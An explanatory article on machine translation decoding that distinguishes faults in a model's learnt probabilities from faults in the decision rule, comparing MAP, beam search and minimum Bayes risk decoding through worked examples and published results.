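# Criticising a learnt model's probability distribution and criticising the decision rule applied to it

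## A model's probabilities and the rule that turns them into an output

Many machine-learning systems, including medical classifiers, translation systems and chatbots, work in two stages. A trained model takes an input and assigns a probability to every possible output, then a separate procedure, the decision rule, uses those probabilities to pick one. A bad output may be the fault of the probabilities, the rule, or both. Statisticians made this distinction long ago. Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) separates an inference stage, which learns the probabilities, from a decision stage, which uses them to choose an output. The distinction took its present form in machine translation, where Eikema and Aziz argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) that researchers had been blaming translation models for faults that came at least partly from the decision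 rule.

A single Portuguese sentence shows the problem: "a moda não é adequada". *Moda* means "fashion", but it is also the statistician's word for the mode, the most probable value of a distribution. Aziz, in the lecture *Decoding Algorithms*, lists the ten English outputs to which a translation model gives the highest probability:

| Output | Probability |
|---|---|
| (empty string) | 0.038 |
| the mode | 0.028 |
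| the mode is | 0.024 |
| the mode is inadequate | 0.024 |
| the mode is not adequate | 0.024 |
| the mode is awkward | 0.023 |
| the mode is empty | 0.022 |
| the mode is deficient | 0.021 |
| the mode is poor | 0.019 |
| the fashion isn't fitting | 0.018 |

The usual rule in machine translation returns the most probable output. In this case that output is empty, so a user who typed the sentence would get a blank line.

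In *Decoding is deciding under uncertainty*, Aziz disputes that the model "preferred" silence to every real translation, which would be a reason to call the model bad. The empty string is the most probable single output, but its probability is only 0.038, so the model puts 0.962 on there being some translation. Eight of the ten outputs listed contain the word "mode", and together they hold 0.185. The seven complete sentences, which are all about some defect in the mode or the fashion, hold 0.151, about four times as much as the empty string. The whole list adds up to only 0.241, and the other 0.759 is spread over an endless tail of strings that are each rarer still. The decision rule compared the strings one by one and ignored how much most of them have in common.

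The figures are a teaching illustration, and the argument does not depend on their exact values. An earlier set of slides by Eikema and Aziz, *Sampling-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, uses the same ten sentences with different probabilities, including 0.0645 for the empty string.

### Where the probabilities come from

No language model stores a table like the one above. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, plus a special marker that ends the text. Given the input and whatever tokens have come so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a complete output y = (y₁, …, yₙ) for an input x is the product of these:

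p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In Aziz's example, the input is "bom dia". The model gives "good" a probability of 0.1 as the first token, "morn-" 0.15 after "good", "-ing" 0.2 after "good morn-", and the end marker 0.7 after "good morning". The output "good morning" therefore has probability 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.0021. Because the end marker is itself a token, it can come first, which makes the translation empty. The probability of an empty translation is a single factor, whereas that of a five-token sentence is the product of six.

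Training sets these numbers, usually by maximum likelihood. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters so as to raise the total log-probability of the translations in the training data. Suppose the data held just five human translations of "bom dia": "good morning" twice, and "morning!", "hello" and "hey there!" once each. A model free to fit those five and nothing else would maximise

2 log p(good morning) + log p(morning!) + log p(hello) + log p(hey there!)

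with the probabilities summing to one. The solution is the observed frequencies, 0.4 for "good morning" and 0.2 for each of the others. Real models share their parameters across millions of inputs and fit such frequencies only roughly, but the aim is the same. Nothing in the calculation concerns which greeting to print. Maximum likelihood, as Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, put it, "is oblivious to our desire to form predictions".

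### Utility and expected utility

Something else has to supply the choice. A decision rule, in the definition that Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, use, is a mapping from a distribution to one outcome. The rule that returns the mode goes by the name of MAP decoding, short for maximum a posteriori. (The name is a historical accident, since these models involve no prior and hence no posterior.)

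A more general kind of rule starts from a utility function u(h, y), a number for how good it is to return h if y is the right output. Nobody knows the right output at the time of the decision, so the rule averages over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability:

EU(h) = Σ_y p(y | x) · u(h, y)

This is the expected utility of h. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding returns the output with the highest expected utility. "Risk" here means expected loss, and a loss is a utility with the sign reversed.

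Outside translation, the same arithmetic can justify rejecting a class even when the classifier gives it a very high probability. *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* sets the loss for missing a cancer at 1000 and the loss for a false alarm at 1. Suppose a patient's X-ray gives a cancer probability of 0.01. Declaring the patient healthy has an expected loss of 0.01 × 1000 = 10, and declaring cancer has an expected loss of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, so declaring cancer is the better decision even though it is probably wrong. If the hospital later reduced the 1000 to 50, the expected loss of declaring the patient healthy would fall to 0.5, and that would become the better decision. The model would not need retraining, because the cancer probability would still be 0.01, whereas a system that had learnt to map X-rays straight to decisions would.

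MAP decoding turns out to be a special case. Let the utility be 1 when h and y are identical and 0 otherwise. Then

EU(h) = p(h | x) · 1 + Σ_{y ≠ h} p(y | x) · 0 = p(h | x),

and the output with the highest expected utility is the one with the highest probability. The result goes back at least to Kumar and Byrne in 2002. It means that anyone who returns the mode has in effect adopted a utility, one that gives a near-perfect paraphrase the same score as a blank line. For a choice between two diagnoses that may be reasonable. For translation, where one sentence has many good renderings, it is a strange standard, and no one who grades translations by hand would use it.

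### The two rules on a small example

This toy example can be worked by hand. It has a distribution over five outputs and uses invented similarities as utilities. The outputs are the empty string (E), "the fashion isn't fitting" (F), "the mode is inadequate" (I), "the mode is not adequate" (N) and "the mode is poor" (P). Each row below is a candidate to return, and each lettered column is an output that might be correct.

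| Candidate | Probability | E | F | I | N | P | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.300 |
| F | 0.22 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.366 |
| I | 0.18 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.458 |
| N | 0.16 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.476 |
| P | 0.14 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.388 |

For N the sum is 0.30 × 0 + 0.22 × 0.4 + 0.18 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 1 + 0.14 × 0.6 = 0.476. MAP decoding returns E, the empty string, while MBR decoding returns N, which is only fourth in probability. N has the higher total because it is fairly similar to the other non-empty candidates, whereas the empty string's total of 0.30 comes entirely from matching itself.

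MBR decoding can still return an empty output if the model gives it enough probability. If the probability of E rises to q and the other four probabilities shrink in proportion, the expected utility of N becomes 0.68 × (1 − q), and E has the higher expected utility once q exceeds about 0.405. Both rules then return the empty output, and it makes sense to criticise the probabilities rather than the decision rule.

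In their slides, Eikema and Aziz make the same comparison with a real metric, ChrF, which scores the overlap of short character sequences from 0 to 100. The empty string has an expected utility of 25.92, while the candidate "the mode isn't adequate" has an expected utility of 40.87, although it is not among the ten most probable outputs.

The choice of utility matters as much as the decision to use one. Eikema and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution on the number line that has two humps. With negative squared error as the utility, the best answer is the mean, which falls between the humps, where there is almost no probability. For the same distribution, a utility that rewards only close neighbours moves the best answer to the peak of the larger hump.

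### Distribution, criterion and search

People who talk about "what the model outputs" usually conflate three things. The distribution comes from training. The criterion, which somebody chose, ranks candidate outputs, for example by probability or expected utility. The search looks for the candidate that ranks highest.

Search can fail on its own. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) points out that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, so no program can check them all. The standard shortcut is beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, extends each by every possible token, retains the most probable few and repeats. With a beam of one this becomes greedy search, which takes the most probable token at every step. In Aziz's "bom dia" example, greedy search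 begins with "a", which at 0.15 is more probable than "good" or "morn-". The most probable continuation is then the end marker, at 0.001. The program returns the single word "a", with probability 0.00015, although "morning" has probability 0.0060, forty times as much. The search missed a candidate that the criterion ranks higher, which is a search error rather than a fault in the distribution or the criterion.

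MBR decoding also needs a search, and it has to estimate expected utility because the exact value is a sum over infinitely many outputs. Eikema and Aziz drew 30 random outputs from the model and used them both as candidates and as stand-ins for the right answer, so each candidate's score was its average similarity to the 30. Such estimates are rough. With 20 draws per candidate, the estimates for the ChrF figures of 25.92 and 40.87 were 18.64 and 47.42, which are still far enough apart to give the same choice.

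Translation researchers had an older vocabulary with only two terms for faults. Stahlberg's survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) defines a search error as the decoder not finding the highest-scoring translation, and a model error as the model assigning a higher probability to a worse translation. By that definition the Portuguese example is a model error. But the definition assumes that an output's probability should track its quality. Probability under maximum likelihood estimates how often an output occurs, so a good sentence with many equally good variants will have a low probability because the variants share the total. Whether to rank outputs by probability is a question about the decision criterion, but the term "model error" treats it as a question about the model. When Stahlberg and Byrne removed every search error, the empty string scored highest for more than half of their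 test sentences, which under this vocabulary could look like evidence against translation models.

### Why one random draw is not a recommendation

Another way to get an output from a model is to draw one at random. Unbiased sampling draws the first token from the model's probabilities, then the second from its probabilities given the first, and so on until it draws the end marker. Over many draws, each output appears about as often as its probability implies, so a large sample represents the distribution well, but a single draw does not. In the Portuguese example, one draw has a 3.8% chance of being empty and a 76% chance of being a string outside the top ten.

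Aziz and Eikema (2025), in *Harnessing LM Uncertainty for Decision Making*, give the question "Who pushed Big Bird?" and nine sampled answers. Five name Elmo in various wordings, three name Grover, including one that reads "Grover, for sure", and one names Oscar. A user who got the "for sure" answer would take it for a confident verdict, although six of the nine answers name someone else. The words "for sure" are part of the sampled text and do not indicate how the model's probability is spread across the answers.

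A program that draws once and prints the result does map a distribution to an output, so it could be called a randomised rule, but it has no criterion for choosing among candidates. Its expected utility is the average of the candidates' expected utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so it cannot exceed that of the best candidate. In the toy example it is 0.383, compared with 0.476 for MBR decoding and 0.300 for MAP decoding, so under this utility returning the mode is worse than drawing at random. In real systems a single draw tends to do badly. Eikema and Aziz tested six translation directions on texts from outside the held-out training data, using METEOR, which measures similarity to a human translation. Single samples averaged 22.4 and beam search averaged 28.6. They did not treat this as a fault in the model, because they had never proposed using a single sample as a prediction.

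Many programs alter the distribution before they draw from it. One common setting, the temperature τ, raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If three tokens have probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 raises the 0.5 to about 0.66 and lowers the 0.2 to about 0.11. Other settings delete unlikely tokens. Outputs drawn this way reflect both the model and the alteration, so a critic who wants to know what the model learnt has to undo the alteration or switch it off.

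### What each critic asserts

Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, state that MBR decoding guarantees an optimal decision in expectation for the given utility and distribution, but that the decision may be poor for another utility. Each kind of criticism concerns the utility, the distribution, or the way the rule combines them.

A critic of the distribution claims that the model's probabilities don't match how likely each output is to be right, regardless of how those probabilities are used.

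A critic of the decision rule claims that, even if the model's probabilities are correct, the rule returns a worse output than it could have, as measured by the utility that matters for the task.

Criticising the distribution requires evidence about frequencies, such as whether outputs given a probability of 0.2 are right a fifth of the time. To criticise the decision rule, one needs a utility and a candidate output that scores better under it. Both criticisms can be true of the same system. Human translators hardly ever return an empty translation, so the model's probability of 0.038 for the empty string is probably too high. But that criticism concerns only a few percentage points of probability. The user saw a blank line because the decision rule chose the empty string, even though the model gave a 96% probability to non-empty translations.

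## The dispute over empty translations

Translation researchers knew before 2019 that a more thorough search could make translations worse. A wider beam usually leads to more probable outputs, but Koehn and Knowles reported in 2017 that quality drops once the beam gets too wide. The problem became known as the beam search curse. Stahlberg's survey, *Neural Machine Translation*, shows this effect in an English–German system built on the Transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. Quality peaked at a beam of 10 and then fell steadily because the translations became too short.

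In one of the survey's examples, the system had written a German sentence as far as "Stadtrat" (city council) and could either continue with "der" or put a full stop. "Der" was the more probable next token, so greedy search continued. But each further token multiplies the sentence's probability by a number below 1, and the version with the full stop was almost finished. A wide beam kept both versions, and the short, incomplete one ended up with the higher probability. Practitioners worked around the problem with small beams and corrections for length. Nobody knew how bad the true mode was, because no available search was guaranteed to find it.

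### Finding the true mode

Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search program that can find the model's most probable translation. Adding a token to a partial translation always lowers its probability, so once the program has a complete translation with probability p, it can discard any partial translation whose probability is below p, along with every translation that begins with it.

In the "bom dia" example, the complete output "morning" has a probability of 0.0060. The words "good morning" have a probability of 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.003 even before the end marker, so a program that has found "morning" can discard every sentence that starts with "good morning", however long. The search takes its first threshold from the output of beam search. It then follows one partial translation as far as it can before trying the next, and raises the threshold whenever it finds a better complete translation.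 At each step it tries the end marker first, so it starts by checking the empty translation.

Stahlberg and Byrne ran this search on all 2,169 sentences of an English–German news test set. BLEU, the score in the table, measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Search errors | Empty outputs |
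|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search missed the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences, and its German output was usable only because of these errors. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still made search errors on 53.6% of the sentences. The most probable translation was empty for almost every source sentence of more than 40 tokens. In three other networks, it was empty for between 25.8% and 47.7% of sentences. The system with the best BLEU score had the lowest rate.

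Banning the empty string did not help much. When Stahlberg and Byrne required outputs to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many of the most probable translations were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length. The empty string was the extreme case of a general bias towards short outputs.

Stahlberg and Byrne took the fact that the most probable translation was often empty as evidence that neural translation models fail to capture adequacy, or whether a translation conveys the content of the source. They found it "highly unsatisfactory" that such a system needs "just the right amount of beam search errors" to work. Most explanations at the time also pointed to the model or its training. Sountsov and Sarawagi thought that training underestimates the margin between a correct translation and a shorter one. Murray and Chiang argued that a model which assigns probabilities token by token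 has trouble estimating how much probability the rest of a long sentence will need. Ott and colleagues suspected noisy training data.

### What "model error" takes for granted

The term "model error" presupposes that a better translation should always have a higher probability. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Digging Errors in NMT*, later wrote that requirement as a formula. If Q(y) is the quality of a translation y, an ideal model should satisfy

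P(yᵢ | x) > P(yⱼ | x) whenever Q(yᵢ) > Q(yⱼ).

Maximum likelihood training does not aim to give better translations higher probability. A model that perfectly fits the five human translations of "bom dia" gives "morning!" and "hey there!" the same probability, 0.2. If a grader thinks "morning!" is the better translation, the model fails this requirement even though it matches the translators' frequencies exactly. It could satisfy the grader only by getting those frequencies wrong. A model with entirely correct probabilities can even have a terrible translation as its mode.

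The exact search therefore showed that MAP decoding, done properly, gives very poor translations with these models. Separate evidence was needed to determine whether the models' probabilities were also wrong.

### The reply from Amsterdam

In their 2020 reply, Eikema and Aziz pointed out that almost every complaint about neural translation models rested on outputs of beam search or, in Stahlberg and Byrne's case, on the exact mode. The critics had treated MAP decoding as the obvious way to get a translation and had blamed its failures on the model.

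Their next premise was that the mode is a poor summary of a distribution. They wrote that "a short mode does not imply the model underestimates average sequence length". Suppose the empty string has a probability of 0.001 and every other output is less probable. The mode is then the empty string, but if the other outputs average 20 tokens, the average length under the model is 19.98 tokens, which is hardly a bias towards short translations.

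They accepted that the mode can be a sensible choice when the distribution is sharply peaked, as it often is in classification with a few classes. They argued that translation is different because the probability is spread over so many outputs that even the most probable one may have a tiny share. Which output ranks first is then close to arbitrary.

To judge the distribution, a critic should therefore look at many unbiased samples. Training fits the model's token-by-token process to human translations, so samples drawn from that process should resemble human translations in length, vocabulary and word order. If they do not, the model fits badly, and this criticism applies regardless of the decision rule.

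Eikema and Aziz also examined two popular diagnoses. The first was exposure bias, which arises because a model continues only human-written text in training but continues its own text in use. They pointed out that researchers had studied this only with approximate MAP decoding, which worsens the mismatch by pushing the text away from the training data. The second was label bias, which affects models that must commit to early outputs before receiving the whole input. They thought this diagnosis did not apply because a standard translation model has the full source sentence available at every step.

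### What the samples contained

To test the argument, they trained models to translate German, Nepali and Sinhala to and from English. The German models were trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs and the others on far fewer. They held out 6,000 pairs from each training corpus and compared three sets of translations for them: the human references, unbiased samples and beam search outputs.

The samples matched the references reasonably well in length, but the beam search outputs were shorter in almost all cases. Eikema and Aziz also measured how closely each set followed the training data in its use of single words, adjacent word pairs, and ordered word pairs that need not be adjacent. The references usually came closest, then the samples, then the beam search outputs. The models' fit was therefore good but imperfect, and much of the length bias that people had attributed to them appeared only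 in the beam search outputs.

They then drew 1,000 samples for each sentence to see how widely the probability was spread. The table gives the range across translation directions. The Nepali and Sinhala test sets contained a different kind of text from the models' training data.

| | Held-out training sentences | Test set, German | Test sets, Nepali and Sinhala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of probability covered by the samples | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
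| Sentences for which all 1,000 samples were different | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |
| Sentences for which the beam search output was among the samples | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

For more than half of the German test sentences, the translation a user would have received never appeared in 1,000 draws. The empty string was even rarer in most cases. It appeared at least once for between 7.2% and 29.1% of held-out sentences and between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the translation direction. When it did appear, it appeared 1.2 times on average.

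This doesn't contradict Stahlberg and Byrne, as Eikema and Aziz acknowledged when they said the empty string could well be the mode of many of their distributions too. An output with a probability of about one in a thousand can be the most probable if every other output is less probable.

The Nepali and Sinhala figures are a weak point in the argument. A distribution can be flat because a sentence has many good translations, or because the model has learnt too little to distinguish good ones from bad. Eikema and Aziz acknowledged that the models were much more uncertain on the test sets. They also compared length and vocabulary only on held-out training sentences, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well the models fitted unfamiliar text.

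### The first test of MBR decoding

If the samples were good, a rule that used them should produce good translations. Eikema and Aziz tried MBR decoding with 30 samples per sentence, using METEOR as both the utility and the measure of quality. The table shows the results on the test sets. Its last column shows what a program could achieve by using the human translation to pick the best of the 30 samples.

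| Direction | Beam search | MBR decoding | Best of 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 34.9 | 31.5 | 35.7 |
| German to English | 39.4 | 37.3 | 41.0 |
| English to Nepali | 31.3 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Nepali to English | 17.2 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| English to Sinhala | 30.3 | 34.8 | 36.8 |
| Sinhala to English | 18.4 | 17.7 | 21.6 |
| Average | 28.6 | 28.8 | 32.0 |

On the test sets, MBR decoding did worse than beam search in four of the six translation directions, including both German ones. Eikema and Aziz described it as consistently better for the languages with little training data, but on these sets it was better only for translation into Nepali and Sinhala. On held-out training sentences, it did better in all four directions involving those two languages and slightly worse in the two German ones.

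The comparison also favoured MBR decoding in two ways. MBR decoding chose translations using the same metric that was used to score them, and the beam search in the table used models trained without label smoothing, a common technique that shifts a little of the target probability from the correct token to all the others. With label smoothing, beam search averaged 29.7 on the test sets and beat MBR decoding.

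This was weak as a practical recommendation but more useful as evidence about the distributions. The best of 30 random draws beat beam search in every translation direction, so sampling readily produced good translations, and the difficulty was choosing them. Eikema and Aziz thought that German might just need more samples.

Their conclusion was more moderate than the title of their paper suggests. They wrote that judging a model by its mode is "perfectly reasonable where approximations to MAP decoding are the only viable alternative". Someone who can only run beam search will get whatever the top of the distribution contains, and can reasonably complain if it is bad. But tracing a fault to a design decision, such as the token-by-token factorisation or the training algorithm, requires judging the distribution itself. They also held MAP decoding "at least partially" responsible for the known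 faults, which means the models may be responsible for the rest.

### What still counted against the models

Stahlberg and Byrne had already tried length normalisation, the usual remedy for short translations. It divides a translation's log-probability by its length, so long translations no longer score lower merely because their probabilities are products of more factors. Exact search is much slower with this criterion, and they had results for only 48.3% of the test set.

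| Search | BLEU without length normalisation | BLEU with length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Beam of 10 | 37.0 | 36.3 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 36.4 |

Length normalisation brought the lengths back to normal and recovered most of the lost quality, but exact search still scored 0.6 BLEU below ordinary beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne took the remaining gap as a sign that the "fundamental modelling problem" was still there. The result can also be read as pointing to the decision rule, because length normalisation repaired nearly all of the damage by changing only how outputs are ranked, leaving every probability as it was. Stahlberg and Byrne objected that such corrections have no justification in probability theory. That is true, but it also means that the last 0.6 points could be due to a crude ranking criterion. A further experiment supports this. When they made exact search return the most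 probable translation of the same length as the beam search output, it scored 37.0, the same as beam search.

Yan and colleagues made a more serious attempt to examine the model apart from the search. They agreed that the mode alone reveals little about a model, because two models may both have an empty mode while one has excellent translations just below it and the other has rubbish. So they extended the exact search to find the ten most probable translations, and measured whether ranking them by probability matched ranking them by quality according to COMET, a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations. The match was close to random among the top ten, but clearly better than random among 200 random samples per sentence.

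The first result is a fault only if probability ought to rank translations by quality. If the top ten translations all have tiny and nearly equal probabilities, as Eikema and Aziz would expect, their order carries little information and there's no reason for it to match COMET's ranking. But other results from Yan and colleagues count against the distributions. They scored the random samples for quality and ranking together, on a scale where 0 means translations of average quality.

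| English–German model | BLEU with beam search | Empty modes | Score of random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.2 | 64.7% | −106.8 |
| Without label smoothing | 26.8 | 34.9% | −25.1 |
| With added machine-translated training data | 28.1 | 0.9% | 10.4 |

A model that had learnt how humans translate would produce samples as good as human translations. The standard model's samples were far worse, and they improved a great deal when label smoothing was switched off. This is evidence that the learnt probabilities were faulty, and that part of the fault came from the decision to train with label smoothing. Beam search hid the difference almost completely, since switching off label smoothing barely changed the BLEU scores.

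The table also shows that the rate of empty modes is a poor measure of a system's usefulness. The rate fell from 65% to under 1% while BLEU changed by less than a point. Yan and colleagues noted that the third model would look nearly perfect by that measure, although their other scores showed it was not.

### More samples

The claim that MAP decoding caused the known biases implied that a rule that does not seek the mode should show less of them. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, found that this was only partly true. MBR decoding was less affected than beam search by training data in which some "translations" were just copies of the source. But it still used common words too often and rare words too seldom, and its outputs were too short if the utility favoured short translations. Some of the faults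 now came from the utility instead of the search for the mode, and users can change the utility.

In their follow-up paper, Eikema and Aziz asked whether MBR decoding has its own version of the beam search curse. They used BEER as the utility and raised the number of samples from 30 to 405, and quality rose steadily for all the language pairs they tried. BLEU rose at a similar rate, so the gains were not limited to BEER scores. More computation under MBR decoding thus met the criterion more closely and also improved the translations, whereas a better search under MAP decoding eventually finds outputs that nobody wants.

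Comparing 405 candidates with 405 samples takes 164,025 evaluations of the utility for a single sentence. To reduce this computation, Eikema and Aziz split the work into two stages. They used a fast measure of word overlap to pick the best 50 candidates, then used BEER to compare those 50 with 100 samples. With candidates from several sources, including beam search, the method beat standard beam search on BEER for translation from English into German, Romanian and Nepali. On BLEU, it scored higher for Romanian and Nepali but 0.4 points lower for German. It was also much slower. On the German test, beam search took 194 seconds, while a two-stage run with 405 candidates took about 8,800 seconds, most of it spent generating candidates.

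### Learnt utilities

All these experiments used utilities that mainly count shared words or characters, which score a good translation lower for being worded differently. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) instead used BLEURT, a neural network trained, like COMET, on human ratings. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence and paid professional translators to mark the errors in the results. The error scores below are for English to German. A minor error counts as 1 and a major error as 5, so lower is better.

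| Output | Error score | Average log-probability under the model |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 0.388 | −38.0 |
| Beam search | 2.030 | −11.5 |
| MBR decoding, sentence-level BLEU | 1.855 | −11.2 |
| MBR decoding, ChrF | 2.139 | −13.2 |
| MBR decoding, YiSi | 2.445 | −11.4 |
| MBR decoding, BLEURT v0.1 | 1.571 | −18.7 |
| MBR decoding, BLEURT v0.2 | 1.661 | −24.4 |

Both versions of BLEURT gave significantly better translations than beam search, and those translations were far less probable under the model. The human translation was the best and the least probable. Two of the other utilities, ChrF and YiSi (which uses a neural network to compare the meanings of words), did worse than beam search, so a poor utility can evidently miss good translations that the distribution contains.

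The same team repeated the test with a worse distribution, from a model a quarter of the size, and translators rated the outputs from 0 to 6. With the large model, MBR decoding scored 4.67 and beam search 4.47. With the small one, MBR decoding scored 3.55 and beam search 4.31. The rule and the utility were unchanged, so the reversal must have come from the samples.

Freitag and colleagues also tested the two uses of the samples separately, as candidates and as stand-ins for the right answer. The BLEURT score fell from 79.0 to 76.2 when the small model supplied only the stand-ins, and to 73.0 when it supplied only the candidates. The small model's samples were evidently more useful for judging translations than for providing them. This is the clearest result in the dispute in favour of those who criticised the models, because it shows that a better rule can't make up for a poor distribution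 and may even lose more quality from it than beam search does.

### MBR decoding today

Learnt utilities brought a new problem, because a program that picks the candidate with the highest BLEURT or COMET score will also pick up that metric's mistakes. Researchers had assumed that they could get round this by grading the output with a different metric. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested that assumption in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, using 128 translations of each sentence sampled from Google's language model Gemini 1.0 Pro. They found that neural metrics overrate translations chosen with other neural metrics. With the neural metric MetricX as the utility, MBR decoding cut the MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.66 and also improved the score on another neural metric.

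Across six language pairs, human raters found MBR decoding with a single learnt utility no better than greedy search, possibly because it favoured fluent but inaccurate candidates. The 2021 result was more favourable, but it came from a different model, a different baseline and mostly different languages. When the program instead ranked the candidates under several utilities and chose the one with the best average rank, human raters found the translations significantly better than those of greedy search. So the samples did contain better translations than the ones selected using single utilities.

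The problem is now familiar enough to affect how the field runs its competitions. In August 2025, WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, published automatic rankings of the competing systems. The organisers warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that these rankings may favour systems that use MBR decoding or similar methods, and said that the official ranking would come from human evaluation.

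Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found the same bias with five utilities and three variants of MBR decoding. In one example, decoding with ChrF selects a German sentence about postponing a meeting that ends in the odd verb "postponieren". The sentence shares many characters with other candidates and earns a higher ChrF score than the ordinary translation, but COMET rates it lower. Across an English–German test set, using COMET as the utility raised the COMET score by 8.0 points and lowered BLEU by 0.5. Comparing each candidate with 256 samples instead of 4 improved the results on every metric, including those not used as the utility, but did not remove the bias. To reduce it, they treat the table of pairwise scores as a noisy signal and keep only its strongest patterns before choosing a translation.

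With large language models, MBR decoding has become a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation on each answer instead of on training. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) generated 1,024 candidates for each of 960 English sentences, in three target languages and with four models. For one model, about 60% of the sentences had reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while many others kept improving. Sentences tended to gain more from extra candidates when the model spread its probability more evenly over the next token (rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.69). This fits Eikema and Aziz's (2020) argument that looking beyond a single high-probability output matters most when the distribution is flat. However, the gains were measured in COMET, which was also the utility used for decoding, so they probably overstate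 the improvement a reader would notice.

In their 2020 proposal, Eikema and Aziz insisted on unbiased samples, because only those represent what the model has learnt. Researchers now use epsilon sampling instead, as Kovacs, Soetedjo, Garcia Gilabert and their colleagues all did, because it gives better translations. This method removes every token whose probability falls below a small threshold, such as 0.005 or 0.02, before each draw. Removing rare tokens would help less if the models' probabilities for them were right, so even the people who now use MBR decoding do not fully trust the model's distribution.

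## Why the most probable output can be bad even if the probabilities are right

Eikema and Aziz's defence of translation models is one case of a more general argument. If the decision rule would still return a bad output when applied to the true probabilities, then a perfect model would show the same defect, so the defect alone is not evidence that the model is imperfect.

Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, turned this reasoning into a test of decision rules, which he called the oracle criterion. A rule passes if it gives good outputs when applied to the exact distribution that produced the training data. If a rule fails, training the model better won't fix the problem. Yoshida meant the test as a thought experiment, since we have only a finite sample from that distribution.

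The argument's first premise, that a correct distribution can have a bad mode, is a matter of arithmetic. Its second premise, that the distribution a particular model was supposed to learn has such a mode, depends on the data and is much harder to establish.

### A thousand tosses of a biased coin

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and is tossed 1,000 times, a particular sequence with h heads has probability 0.6^h × 0.4^(1000−h). Changing any tail to a head multiplies this probability by 1.5, so the most probable sequence is 1,000 heads in a row.

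If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, with a probability of about 1.4 × 10^-222. A particular sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails has a probability of about 5.2 × 10^-293, more than 10^70 times smaller. But there are about 5 × 10^290 sequences with exactly 600 heads and only one with 1,000, so the number of heads falls between 550 and 650 about 99.9% of the time. Someone who judged the coin by its most probable sequence would conclude that it never lands tails, even though all the probabilities are correct.

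Whether the mode is a bad answer depends on the utility function. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads. As a forecast of the number of heads, this is wrong by about 400. But it is the best guess at the individual tosses, because it gets 600 right on average, whereas a sequence drawn at random from the same coin gets 520 right (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

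In a similar example from Yoshida, each of the four words in a sentence has one common choice with a probability of 10% and 90 rare choices with a probability of 1% each. The most probable sentence consists of the four common words, but about 66% of sentences sampled from this distribution contain none of them. An unrepresentative output isn't always a defect, though. Yoshida thinks this one would suit a technical manual but not a translated novel.

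### Typicality

The surprisal of an outcome is the negative logarithm of its probability, here to base 2, and the entropy of a distribution is its average surprisal. One toss of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time has an entropy of 0.971 bits. By the law of large numbers, the average surprisal per toss in a long sequence is almost always close to the entropy. This result is called the asymptotic equipartition property, and the sequences whose average surprisal is within a small margin of the entropy form the typical set. A sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails is in the typical set because its average surprisal equals the entropy. A sequence of 1,000 heads is more probable, but its average surprisal is only 0.737 bits, too low for the typical set.

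If translation models behaved like the coin, long translations drawn from them would almost never be the mode. In his slides, Aziz adds that the same would hold for the human translations in the training data. Maximum likelihood estimation fits a process that could have generated the data, and the data amount to one very long draw from it. But the usual proofs of this behaviour require tosses that are independent or nearly so. In a neural language model, each token can depend on everything before it, and Aziz accepts that standard forms of typicality "cannot be guaranteed". He instead offers an empirical sign of typicality, which is that model samples and human translations have fairly similar surprisal, while beam search outputs do not.

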